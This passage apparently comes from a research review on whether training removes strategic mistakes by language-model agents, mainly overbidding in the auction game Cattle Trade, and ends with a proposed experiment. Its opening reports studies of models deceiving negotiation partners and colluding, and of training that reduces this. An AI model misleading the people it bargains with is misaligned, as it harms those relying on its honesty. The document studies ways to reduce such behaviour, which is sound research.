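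Some evidence suggests that training can reduce deception. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a task in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, penalizing the seller for leaving the buyer with false beliefs. On their measure of misled beliefs, the instruction-tuned model scored 0.49 and the trained one 0.11, a reduction of 77.6%. The task score also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40, which they don't regard as a significant sacrifice. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues reduced the misled-beliefs score to 0.25 and left the task score at 0.52, so imitation may reduce deception with less loss of task performance. Telling a much larger Llama model to be truthful didn't work, and its misled-beliefs score was 0.75.

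The training optimized the same measure used to report these results, and a language model estimated what the buyer believed. People rated the dialogues used to choose the measure, but not the trained model's dialogues. The experiment also included neither price haggling nor self-play, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would still work against an opponent that is also learning.

Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the model's limit, more varied opponents (possibly including earlier versions of the model), and training that teaches limits before profit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used such a penalty with a fixed opponent. Any bid above the buyer's budget ended the negotiation with the worst possible reward, −1. Their buyer first learned to open low, then deadlocked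 in many negotiations, and finally recovered as it learned when to concede. Lost deals may therefore be a stage that further training can correct.

A broader remedy is to penalize several kinds of harm at once. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) defined a reward as the model's payoff minus penalties for being exploitable, colluding, and harming others. In negotiation, the penalty for harming others is the rate at which talks break down. They first fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B to imitate scripted strategies, then applied the reward in games against scripted opponents.

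| Model and stage | Payoff | Extra payoff to exploiters | Breakdown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 6.04 | 0.06 | 70% |
| Gemma, after imitation | 7.05 | 6.03 | 56% |
| Gemma, after the new reward | 10.93 | 0.14 | 60% |
| Qwen, untrained | 1.08 | 1.50 | 70% |
| Qwen, after imitation | 1.75 | 2.00 | 57% |
| Qwen, after the new reward | 2.17 | 0.00 | 60% |

The two models played different negotiation games, so their payoffs aren't comparable. Imitation made both models too accommodating. The second stage corrected this and raised their payoffs further, but talks broke down slightly more often than after imitation alone. Arumugam and colleagues did not measure honesty.

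It isn't clear that the penalties caused the improvement. In the published algorithm, the trainer subtracts the same penalty from every game in a group and then compares each game with the group's average, which cancels the penalty out. Arumugam and colleagues recognize this risk and say that they estimate exploitability separately for each game. But they make the estimate from other games, so it can't show which moves in the current game made the model exploitable. Training on payoff alone could have produced the same results, and the study includes no model trained that way for comparison.

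## Can fine-tuning without self-play remove the same failures?

Fine-tuning on correct answers has removed some strategic mistakes without self-play, including one that changing the prompt did not fix. It works best when someone can compute the right move, which is impossible for most decisions in Cattle Trade. It can also make other mistakes more common in games not used in training.

### Teaching a model to keep its points

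*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) began with GPT-4o giving points away, a failure that is almost the opposite of reckless bidding. The researchers had GPT-4o play three two-player games, each with six sets of payoffs. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperates or defects, and the other sees that choice before responding. In the trust game, the first player can hand over money, which then grows, and the second player either returns some of it or keeps it all. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get very little if the second player rejects it.

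GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time after the other player had cooperated, compared with 31% for people, although defecting would always have earned it more. It also barely responded to the payoffs. Its cooperation rate as first mover ranged from 94% to 100% across different payoffs, while people's ranged from 18% to 43%. A firm that wants an agent to maximize its profit would count this generosity as a mistake, though generosity isn't always one.

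Telling GPT-4o to be purely self-interested did not help. It still cooperated every time the other player had just cooperated, and it cooperated more often with players who had just defected (34% of the time, up from 2%). This was a weak test of prompting, though, because answers were limited to 20 characters, which left no room for a calculation.

### Computing the right answer

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate 400 worked solutions to the prisoner's dilemma, each with different payoffs. To compute the best strategy, they had to assume how often the opponent would cooperate. They used the average expectations of 112 people in an earlier experiment, who thought the other player would cooperate 33% of the time when moving first, 28% in reply to cooperation and 11% in reply to defection.

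In one example, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. The first mover can expect:

cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

A self-interested player should therefore cooperate when it moves first and always defect when it moves second, because defecting then earns it 90 instead of 81, or 38 instead of 34.

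Lu and colleagues trained a second version of GPT-4o to follow a Kantian rule, which also considers what would happen if everyone played the same way. It maximizes

U(x) = (1 − κ) · F(x, y) + κ · F(x, x)

where x is the player's strategy, y is the assumed opponent's strategy, and F(a, b) is what strategy a earns on average against strategy b, counting both seats equally. With κ = 0, this is plain self-interest. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5.

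In the example above, the self-interested strategy earns 51.16 against the assumed opponent and 62 against itself, so U is 56.58. The strategy of cooperating first and also returning cooperation earns 49.68 against the assumed opponent but 81 against itself, so U is 65.34. The Kantian player therefore returns cooperation.

### What the fine-tuned models did

The table shows how often each model made each of three second-mover decisions, averaged over the six sets of payoffs. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model that Lu and colleagues tested without fine-tuning.

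| Decision | Best for a self-interested player | GPT-4o | GPT-4o told to be self-interested | GPT-4o fine-tuned to be self-interested | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns cooperation (prisoner's dilemma) | never | 98% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Returns money (trust game) | never | 95% | 97% | 55% | 0% |
| Accepts an unequal split (ultimatum game) | always | 92% | 95% | 56% | 100% |

Fine-tuning completely removed the mistake in the game used for training, but removed less than half of it in the trust game, which was not used for training. In the ultimatum game, it created a new mistake. Accepting the most unequal split earns 15 points and rejecting it earns 10, but GPT-4o, which accepted this split 54% of the time before fine-tuning, never accepted it afterwards. Lu and colleagues describe the fine-tuned model's overall acceptance rate as high, but a self-interested player should accept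 every time.

The fine-tuned model also made a new mistake in the prisoner's dilemma by always cooperating when it moved first. Under the assumptions built into its training examples, defecting first gives a higher payoff in five of the six test versions. Lu and colleagues suspect the mistake came from their choice of examples, which favored payoffs for which a self-interested player would act differently from an altruistic or envious one. Cooperating first is correct in many of those examples, and the model seems to have learned the most common answer instead of how to calculate the right one.

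The Kantian model responded better to the payoffs. It returned cooperation almost every time in five of the six versions and 32% of the time in the sixth. In that version, mutual cooperation pays each player 45, but the two players average 50 when one exploits the other, so the Kantian rule favors defecting after cooperation.

Lu and colleagues also had pairs of fine-tuned models, none of them trained on pricing, set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. The equilibrium price for a single round is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93 and earn about 50% more. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds, from three runs per setting.

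| Prompt | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Mentions undercutting the rival | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

Both fine-tuned versions charged less than GPT-4o. Lower prices are good for consumers, but they aren't better play by a self-interested firm, because in a repeated game both firms earn more if they keep prices high. Changing the wording of the prompt affected prices at least as much as fine-tuning did.

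The o3-mini results suggest that some models can avoid such mistakes without this kind of fine-tuning. But these games can be described in a few lines, and a model that can work out the best reply in them may still lose track of its money over 50 turns.

### From economics exercises to games

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on economics problems and then tested whether it played games better. They started with an open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and 1,800 problems, mostly multiple-choice. A larger model, QwQ-32B, attempted the problems, and they trained the smaller model to imitate the 868 solutions that reached the correct answer. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 5 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and −4 or −5 for a badly formatted one. The training needed only one GPU. Reinforcement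 learning without the imitation stage did not fully converge.

Zhou and colleagues tested each stage on 300 new problems and two sets of ten games. In the first set, the model played a copy of itself, and they counted how often the result was a Nash equilibrium. In the second set, it played GPT-4o mini.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
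| New problems solved, out of 300 | 145 | 179 | 186 |
| Games ending in equilibrium | 59% | 63% | 69% |
| Win rate against GPT-4o mini | 49% | 53% | 56% |

The model improved at games without playing any during training, but the improvement is small and uneven. Two of the ten games account for about three quarters of the rise in equilibrium play, and in a pricing duopoly the model reached equilibrium in only two of 20 attempts, down from three. Its win rate against GPT-4o mini rose from 49% to 56%, but with only ten matches per game, this could be luck. The results in the games most like Cattle Trade are encouraging, though they have the same small sample. Wins rose from four to five in a sealed-bid auction, from seven to nine in negotiation and from three to seven in three-card poker.

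Zhou and colleagues argue that the model acquired a general tendency to look for equilibria. A narrower explanation is that it had practiced the relevant skills, since its training problems included 250 on working backwards through sequential games, 150 on risk in auctions and 100 on finding equilibria. Practicing specific skills would still be useful for Cattle Trade. A trainer could write thousands of questions about positions from logged games, such as which bids a player with 140 coins can afford or who is leading an auction, and the game software can supply the answers. If a model overbids because it misreads its prompt, such practice might help more than rewards for winning.

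Practice problems may not correct a model that can state the limit but still exceeds it. The models in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* often ranked the best bid first in their written reasoning and then chose another. Zhou and colleagues' method rewards the final choice, but only in a quiz. They did not count individual mistakes during play, so their results don't show whether a mistake corrected in a quiz stays corrected in a game.

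### Training towards a known equilibrium

In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) fine-tuned the open-weight model Gemma 3 12B to play equilibrium strategies in simple two-player games. The model played against copies of itself to produce training data, but most of the reward was based on a known solution instead of the result of the game, so this was not self-play training in the usual sense. One part of the training asked factual questions, such as what payoff the other player would get from a pair of moves. Another asked for the best reply to a given move. A third taught the model to prefer equilibrium outcomes to others. A copy of the model that had not been fine-tuned also graded its play.

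The model rarely reached an equilibrium before fine-tuning and did so much more often afterwards, across 16 training runs with 50 games each. Huh and Mohapatra plot these results but don't print the rates. When a game had several equilibria, the fine-tuned players usually settled on the same one. The exception was Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In that game, the players needed help from a separately fine-tuned model that added rules to their prompts. That success wouldn't count as removing the failure through training, because the prompts changed too.

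Their clearest example of removing a countable mistake is the war of attrition, where two players pay a cost every turn until one surrenders and the other wins a prize worth 5. The cost starts at 2 and halves each turn. If both hold out until turn 30, each has paid almost 4 and neither gets the prize. Untrained players often both surrendered on the same turn, particularly late in the game, while fine-tuned players never did. The game resembles an auction in which bidders can't stop raising, but both players knew the prize's value and the costs, which is far more than Cattle Trade players know about each other.

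Huh and Mohapatra also trained only one player in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two hidden coins match and the other wins if they differ. When both players trained, they earned about the same. When one trained for its own payoff against an untrained opponent, it earned clearly more. Nobody can profit on average from an opponent who chooses heads or tails at random, so the untrained model must have been predictable. The trained player learned to exploit its opponent's habits, so its higher earnings are little evidence of how it would do against a different opponent. A model can learn to exploit its opponent in this way whenever that opponent is fixed, as in Karten and colleagues' simulated markets.

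In another test, players from separate training runs still reached the intended equilibria when paired with each other. So did fine-tuned players paired with untrained ones, which surprised Huh and Mohapatra. Models trained by self-play can fail this kind of test because they develop private conventions. Training towards one known solution partly avoids this problem. However, the players exchanged two rounds of messages before each game, which may have helped them coordinate, and Cattle Trade players can't talk.

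### What each method needs

| Method | What the trainer needs | Is it available for Cattle Trade? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating computed best moves | A formula for the best move | For a few decisions |
| Practice problems | Questions with checkable answers | For rules and budgets, but rarely for strategy |
| Training towards an equilibrium | A known equilibrium | No |
| Imitating a good player | Records of that player's games | Yes |
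| Fixed-opponent training | The rules, a score and a useful opponent | Yes |
| Self-play | The rules, a score and enough games | Yes |

Self-play requires the least knowledge from the trainer, who never has to specify what good play looks like. The other methods can correct a specific mistake more directly. A worked example of passing when the price is too high trains the model on that one decision, whereas a reward for winning is spread over about 180 model calls.

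*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes the first method in general terms, as using a utility function that predicts the right action to generate training examples. In Lu and colleagues' games, that calculation compares eight strategies against an opponent whose behavior is fixed by assumption. In Cattle Trade, the 40 animal cards can appear in about 10³⁴ orders, and four players make decisions over 50 to 60 turns without seeing each other's money. The best bid depends on what three opponents hold and how they will use it later, so a trainer would need to model their whole strategies.

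Bluffing adds another difficulty because a good player must bluff unpredictably. In a given position, it may be best to bluff a third of the time. A single example can't show this, so the training set as a whole would need bluffs in the right proportions. Huh and Mohapatra leave better ways of representing random strategies to future work. Even a computed equilibrium would not protect a player against three unfamiliar opponents.

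A much smaller version of the game might be solvable. With three animals, sets of two cards and no cards dealt at the start, the deck has only 90 possible orders. A researcher could perhaps compute good play for two players and use it as training data, but what the model learned would have to transfer to the full game.

### The code agents as teachers

Müller and Müller's code agents are a practical substitute for optimal play. They can play thousands of games at almost no cost because no language model takes part. For each decision, the trainer would pair the prompt that a language model would have received in that position with the code agent's action as the answer. A template could supply the short explanation that the game requires, for example by stating the player's money, the current price and the reason for passing.

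TrackerAgent is the obvious teacher because it ranks highest among the code agents and never overbids. It uses the buy-right only for cards that complete a set, and it adjusts its trade offers to its estimate of the opponent's money. It makes those estimates from a full record of the game, which a language model doesn't get. Without the estimates, many of TrackerAgent's bids would look arbitrary, and the model could learn only roughly how much TrackerAgent tends to pay. The trainer could avoid this by also teaching the model to keep notes on each rival's money.

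Imitation would also teach a model TrackerAgent's frequent self-bidding. A model like DeepSeek v3.2, which self-bids even more often, might self-bid less after imitating TrackerAgent, but one like Claude Haiku 4.5, which seldom self-bids, would probably do it more. The trainer could delete the examples in which TrackerAgent raises its own bid. Enough examples of passing while leading would remain, because an auction with a bid ends only when everyone passes, including the leader.

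Even perfect examples may not teach the budget limit. If most of them are bids well below the player's budget, a model can copy typical prices without learning to check the budget. The trainer would have to add cases where the price is just above or just below the limit. The balance between them matters, as Lu and colleagues' first mover shows. A model trained mostly on cases where passing is correct might learn to pass regardless of price.

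Gemini 3 Flash is another possible teacher. It played better than TrackerAgent and self-bid much less often, and its recorded games already include explanations. But it played only about 50 of the ranked games, and running more would cost money.

Either teacher would probably improve a small model's play, though not necessarily in unfamiliar conditions. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, imitation fell much further behind self-play on harder versions of the games. A model that copies TrackerAgent also gets little practice at recovering from its own errors, such as spending nearly all its money on the first few animals, because TrackerAgent seldom ends up in the positions those errors create.

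## What experiment would answer the question, and how should its result be read?

The experiment would take one open-weight model, try five ways to stop it from overbidding, and compare how each resulting model and the original play Cattle Trade. If self-play removed the mistake, even under changed rules, and created no new one, the answer would be yes for that model. A failure would be less informative, because the experiment couldn't distinguish a model that can't learn to avoid the mistake from one that had too little training. This is only a proposed design, with sample sizes and costs estimated from published figures.

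### Six versions of one model

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nothing |
| Hints | The prompt adds "check your money before you bid" and tells a leading bidder that it wins if everyone passes |
| More reasoning | The model may write much more before each move |
| Imitation | Fine-tuning on records of the code agents' games |
| Fixed-opponent training | Reinforcement learning against the three code agents |
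| Self-play | Reinforcement learning against copies of the model |

A model with about nine billion parameters, such as the Qwen 3.5 9B that Karten and colleagues trained, would be a practical choice. The experimenter would first have to check that it can follow the game. If many of its answers are invalid, briefly training it to imitate correctly formatted answers would help, and all six versions should start from that trained copy. Otherwise the trained versions might do better only because they had learned the format.

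Both reinforcement-learning versions should get the same reward for winning, with no penalty for overbidding. With a penalty, the experiment would test whether a model can learn to avoid the penalty, which is an easier question. Both versions should also train on the same number of decisions rather than the same number of games, because a self-play game provides training data from all four seats.

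Two of the versions will have trained on the code agents' play, so a fair comparison also needs test opponents that no version has encountered. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would be suitable because it was one of the stronger players in Müller and Müller's study and writes only about 14,800 tokens per game.

### Starting with a smaller game

The smallest preset in the Cattle Trade software is micro-duel, a two-player game that lasts about 20 turns. It is a sensible place to start because fewer decisions separate a mistake from the final result, which makes the mistake easier to learn from. If self-play changed nothing there, the experimenter could fix the training method before paying to train on the full game.

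Counting overbids, however, takes more model calls with micro-duels than with the standard game. The deck has six cards, so each player can bid in about three auctions per game, compared with about 30 in the standard game. Observing 830 auctions would take about 280 micro-duels and 7,000 calls to the tested model, compared with 28 standard games and about 5,000 calls. The choice of animals also matters, because without donkeys the bank pays out nothing and the only money players can misjudge is what they start with.

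### What to count

The experimenter should name overbidding as the main measure before the experiment, because with a dozen measures, one is likely to improve by chance. The share of auctions with an overbid could be compared with Müller and Müller's figures, but it also falls when rivals bid less, because the price then reaches the player's limit less often. The experimenter should therefore also count overbids in only those auctions where the next legal bid was more money than the player had.

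Testing each version of the model on saved positions would completely remove the opponents' influence. The experimenter would collect moments from recorded games when the price has just risen above the money a player has, and give each version the same text. If the unchanged model overbid in 20% of these positions and a trained version in 2%, about 45 positions per version would be enough to detect the difference. The 20% is a guess, but the test would take little compute because each position needs only one model call.

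To assess self-bidding, the experimenter needs to know whether each raise helped the model. Suppose the model leads at 50 coins, everyone else passes, and it raises its own bid to 80. The code agents always do the same thing in the same position, so the software can rerun the auctioneer's code at 50 coins to show what would have happened without the raise.

- If the auctioneer would sell at either price, the raise wasted 30 coins.
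- If the auctioneer would use the buy-right at either price, the raise earned 30 coins.
- If the auctioneer would keep the card at 50 but sells it at 80, the model pays 80 for the card instead of receiving 50 without it. Whether that was wise depends on the card.

Good training should remove raises that only waste coins and keep most others. Trade challenges without money need a similar filter to exclude the sound ones.

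Other measurements would reveal any new faults that training causes. A model that has become too timid, for example, will bid in fewer auctions and finish with more unspent coins. The experimenter should also track invalid answers, the length of the reasoning, and how often the model bluffs or accepts an offer without seeing it. To check whether training makes the model less honest outside the game, the experimenter could have each version haggle in scenarios released by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. They published 4,561 scenarios, for goods costing from about $1 to $10,000, but tested their models on only ten. The same scenarios would show whether a trained buyer pays more than its limit.

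### Changed rules and another auction

If training uses four players and sets of four cards, the tests could use three or five players and sets of three or five cards, which would change how many rivals bid and how much a card is worth. A model that stays within its budget by relying on typical prices from training should overbid again when prices change, while one that compares each bid with the money it has should not.

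The experimenter could test whether the improvement carries over to a different game with ALYMPICS (Mao and colleagues, 2025), which Müller and Müller mention. In it, five players compete for scarce resources through repeated auctions. It has no face-down offers or buy-right, so good habits there could not come from memorizing Cattle Trade. The experimenter would first have to confirm that the model sometimes overbids in ALYMPICS before fine-tuning, because otherwise there would be no overbidding to reduce.

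### How many games?

The standard formula for comparing two rates, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of auctions for each version, and p₁ and p₂ are the two overbidding rates. For a fall from 1.2%, the highest rate among the tested models, to 0.1%, n is about 830. The experimenter would expect about ten overbids from one version and one from the other. For a difference in average scores, the formula is n = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation / difference)², where n is the number of games. The table assumes 30 auctions per game and uses Gemini 3 Flash's standard deviation of 4,026 points.

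| Change to detect | Games per version |
|---|---|
| Overbidding falls from 1.2% to 0.1% | 28 |
| Overbidding falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | 98 |
| Overbidding falls from 1.2% to 0.6% | 130 |
| Win rate rises from 25% to 40% | 150 |
| Average score rises by 1,000 points | 250 |

The overbidding figures are minimums because they treat every auction as independent. A model that tracks its money incorrectly may overbid several times in the same game. If the correlation between auctions in a game were 0.05, which is another guess, the required number of games would rise by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, from 28 to about 70.

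Showing that a mistake has disappeared takes more evidence than showing that it has become rarer. If no overbid occurs in n auctions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Ruling out rates above 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 auctions, or 100 games, without an overbid. Gemini 3 Flash made no overbids in about 50 games, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.2%.

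Playing the same shuffled decks with every version could reduce the number of games needed to compare their scores. Miceli-Barone and colleagues similarly tested each trained model and its untrained original on the same scenarios with the same private limits. If two versions' scores on the same deck had a correlation of 0.5, about 125 decks would be enough instead of 250. The actual correlation may be lower, because one different early bid can change the rest of the game.

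The experimenter also needs several training runs, because the same method can succeed in one run and fail in the next. If a method works half the time, the chance of seeing no success is 50% with one run but about 3% with five. The model from each of the five runs could play 50 of the 250 test games. If the results differ widely between runs, their average won't describe any single run, so the experimenter should report each result separately.

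### What it would cost

Liu and colleagues' self-play runs with a four-billion-parameter model took about 200 GPU-hours each, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargaining runs took up to 192. Karten and colleagues' price-war run lasted a day and took up to 48 GPU-hours, using an H200 and a second GPU for the opponents.

Cattle Trade needs many more calls per game than the price war. A standard Cattle Trade game among four copies of a model takes about 720 calls. A price-war game, with five firms and 32 simulated days, takes at most 160 decisions, or 138,000 across the run's 864 games. At the price-war run's speed, 200 GPU-hours would be enough for about 800 standard Cattle Trade games or 11,500 micro-duels. These estimates are optimistic because Karten and colleagues' model answered without writing out any reasoning. Eight hundred games is very few for this kind of training; He, Li and colleagues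 used almost 52,000 for their social games. The compute required may be a stronger reason than convenience to start with micro-duels.

Five runs each of self-play and fixed-opponent training, at 200 GPU-hours per run, would take 2,000 GPU-hours, and failed attempts would add more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' six main runs took at most about 1,150 GPU-hours, but their whole project took about 3,000. At the same ratio, the Cattle Trade experiment would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $15,000 at an assumed $3 per hour. Imitation would add little, but the commercial models used as opponents would cost extra. Miceli-Barone and colleagues spent about $2,000 on such models.

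### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

If overbidding disappears, training may have taught the model something new or made it apply an existing skill more consistently. Researchers disagree about which of these reinforcement learning usually does. Much of the debate is about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%. If training raises pass@1 but doesn't change pass@64, it has probably made an existing ability more reliable.

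Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reviews the evidence on both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often caught up when both had many attempts. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning mostly amplified patterns from a model's earlier training data. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) similarly argues that finding a truly new solution takes exponentially more computing when the base model rarely succeeds.

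By contrast, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) taught models two skills separately and withheld examples of the two combined. According to Qu, reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But a teacher guided the models on problems at the edge of their ability, so some of the gain probably came from the teacher.

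In the study closest to a game of many turns, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching documents. They gave each version of the model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required one search to find out what to search for next. The untrained model answered 77 questions correctly at least once, the model trained with reinforcement learning answered 81, and the model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems answered 73. The reinforcement-learning model solved five questions that the untrained model did not and missed one that the untrained model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. Its advantage over the imitation model is more convincing, because it solved nine questions that the imitation model did not and missed one that the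 imitation model solved.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that pass@k cannot settle the debate, because it counts successes without showing which strategy produced them. Qu argues that the answer depends on what the model can do before training, and tested this with two operations on five-digit strings: rotating the string and adding three to its first digit. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning raised one model's success rate to 48%. That model had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, so it had a few successes to learn from. The other two stayed at zero. After they had imitated 100 worked examples, they solved about 5% and 6% of the problems, and reinforcement learning raised these rates to 31%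 and 45%.

An experimenter could make the same kind of measurement before training a model on Cattle Trade, by giving it a saved position and asking how much money it has, whether it can afford a bid of 150, and who is leading. If the model answers correctly but still overbids, it has the separate skills but fails to combine them, and some worked examples before reinforcement learning might help. Wrong answers would be weaker evidence of a missing skill, because some of Qu's models failed when asked to perform one operation alone but still used it correctly in longer problems.

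A model that overbids in 1.2% of auctions already avoids the mistake in most of them, so training would mostly bring out an existing ability by making the model more consistent. The model could still overbid almost every time in particular situations, such as the end of a long auction. Sampling 64 answers at each saved position would reveal these situations. Judging how much money a rival has left is a better candidate for a new ability, because no model in Müller and Müller's study matched TrackerAgent at it.

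### What different results would mean

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Hints remove the mistake | The model had the ability all along and didn't use it |
| Only more reasoning removes it | The model can avoid the mistake but needs more steps to do so |
| Imitation removes it, but reinforcement learning doesn't | The model can learn the behavior, but winning rewards it too weakly |
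| Fixed-opponent training removes it, but self-play doesn't | The copies don't punish the mistake |
| Self-play removes it only under the original rules | The model has learned habits that fit one version of the game |
| Self-play removes it, but the model bids less and wins less | One failure has replaced another |

If hints worked, a business would have little reason to pay for training. But the hints would need the same tests as the trained versions, because advice that stops overbidding might also make the model too cautious. Longer reasoning would be a less attractive solution because it raises the cost of every move. Training could still be worthwhile if it produced the same result with shorter answers.

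A rapid fall in overbidding during training would suggest that the model already had the skill, but the saved positions would provide better evidence. If the original model avoided the mistake in some of its 64 attempts at nearly every position, training mainly made it more consistent. A method that needs less compute, such as training on a few hundred examples, might then work as well.

An apparent success could also be luck. The best of many checkpoints will look better than it is on the decks used to choose it, so the experimenter should test the final checkpoint on a different set. A useful control would be a self-play run in which the software picks the winner of each game at random. If overbidding fell there too, the improvement could not have come from learning which decisions win.

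### If the mistake remains

One trained model that passes all these tests would prove that training can remove overbidding. Failed runs would only be evidence that training is less likely to work for the particular model, reward and amount of training used, not proof that it can't work.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, show that failed runs can be misleading because longer training may succeed. They trained small language models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After the key has failed twice, switching tools is the better choice. When the models' original training data included the switch in at most 1 in 232 of these decisions, none of 90 reinforcement-learning runs learned it, and the failed runs made the switch rarer. But with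 four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it.

A run's chance of learning the switch depended on how many groups of attempts at the same puzzle were likely to include at least one winning switch. The chance was 50% with about 35 such groups and 90% with about 80. These thresholds apply only to that puzzle and training recipe, but an experimenter could make a similar count for Cattle Trade before training.

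If training fails to reduce overbidding, the more likely reason is that overbids affect the result too little for training to correct them, rather than that there are too few examples. If overbids are spread evenly, a model with an overbidding rate of 1.2% makes at least one in about 30% of its games. If the trainer plays each deck eight times, about 94% of these groups of eight will include both games with an overbid and games without one. A weak model may hardly ever succeed at fitting a bluff to a rival's money, so a failure to learn that skill could easily come from too little exploration.

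Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' results also suggest that an experimenter whose Cattle Trade run has failed should repeat the decks and continue the same run instead of starting again. They found that showing the same 400 puzzles eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from one of ten to all ten. Splitting a fixed amount of training into eight fresh starts reduced the chance of success from nine in ten to three in ten.

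The final check would add the penalty for overbidding that the main experiment leaves out. If overbids then disappeared, the model could learn to avoid them, and the reward for winning had been too weak a training signal. If they remained despite the penalty and much longer training, a limit in the model would be a more plausible explanation, especially if the model also gave wrong figures for its own money at the saved positions. Repeating the test with a larger model would show whether that limit depends on model size.
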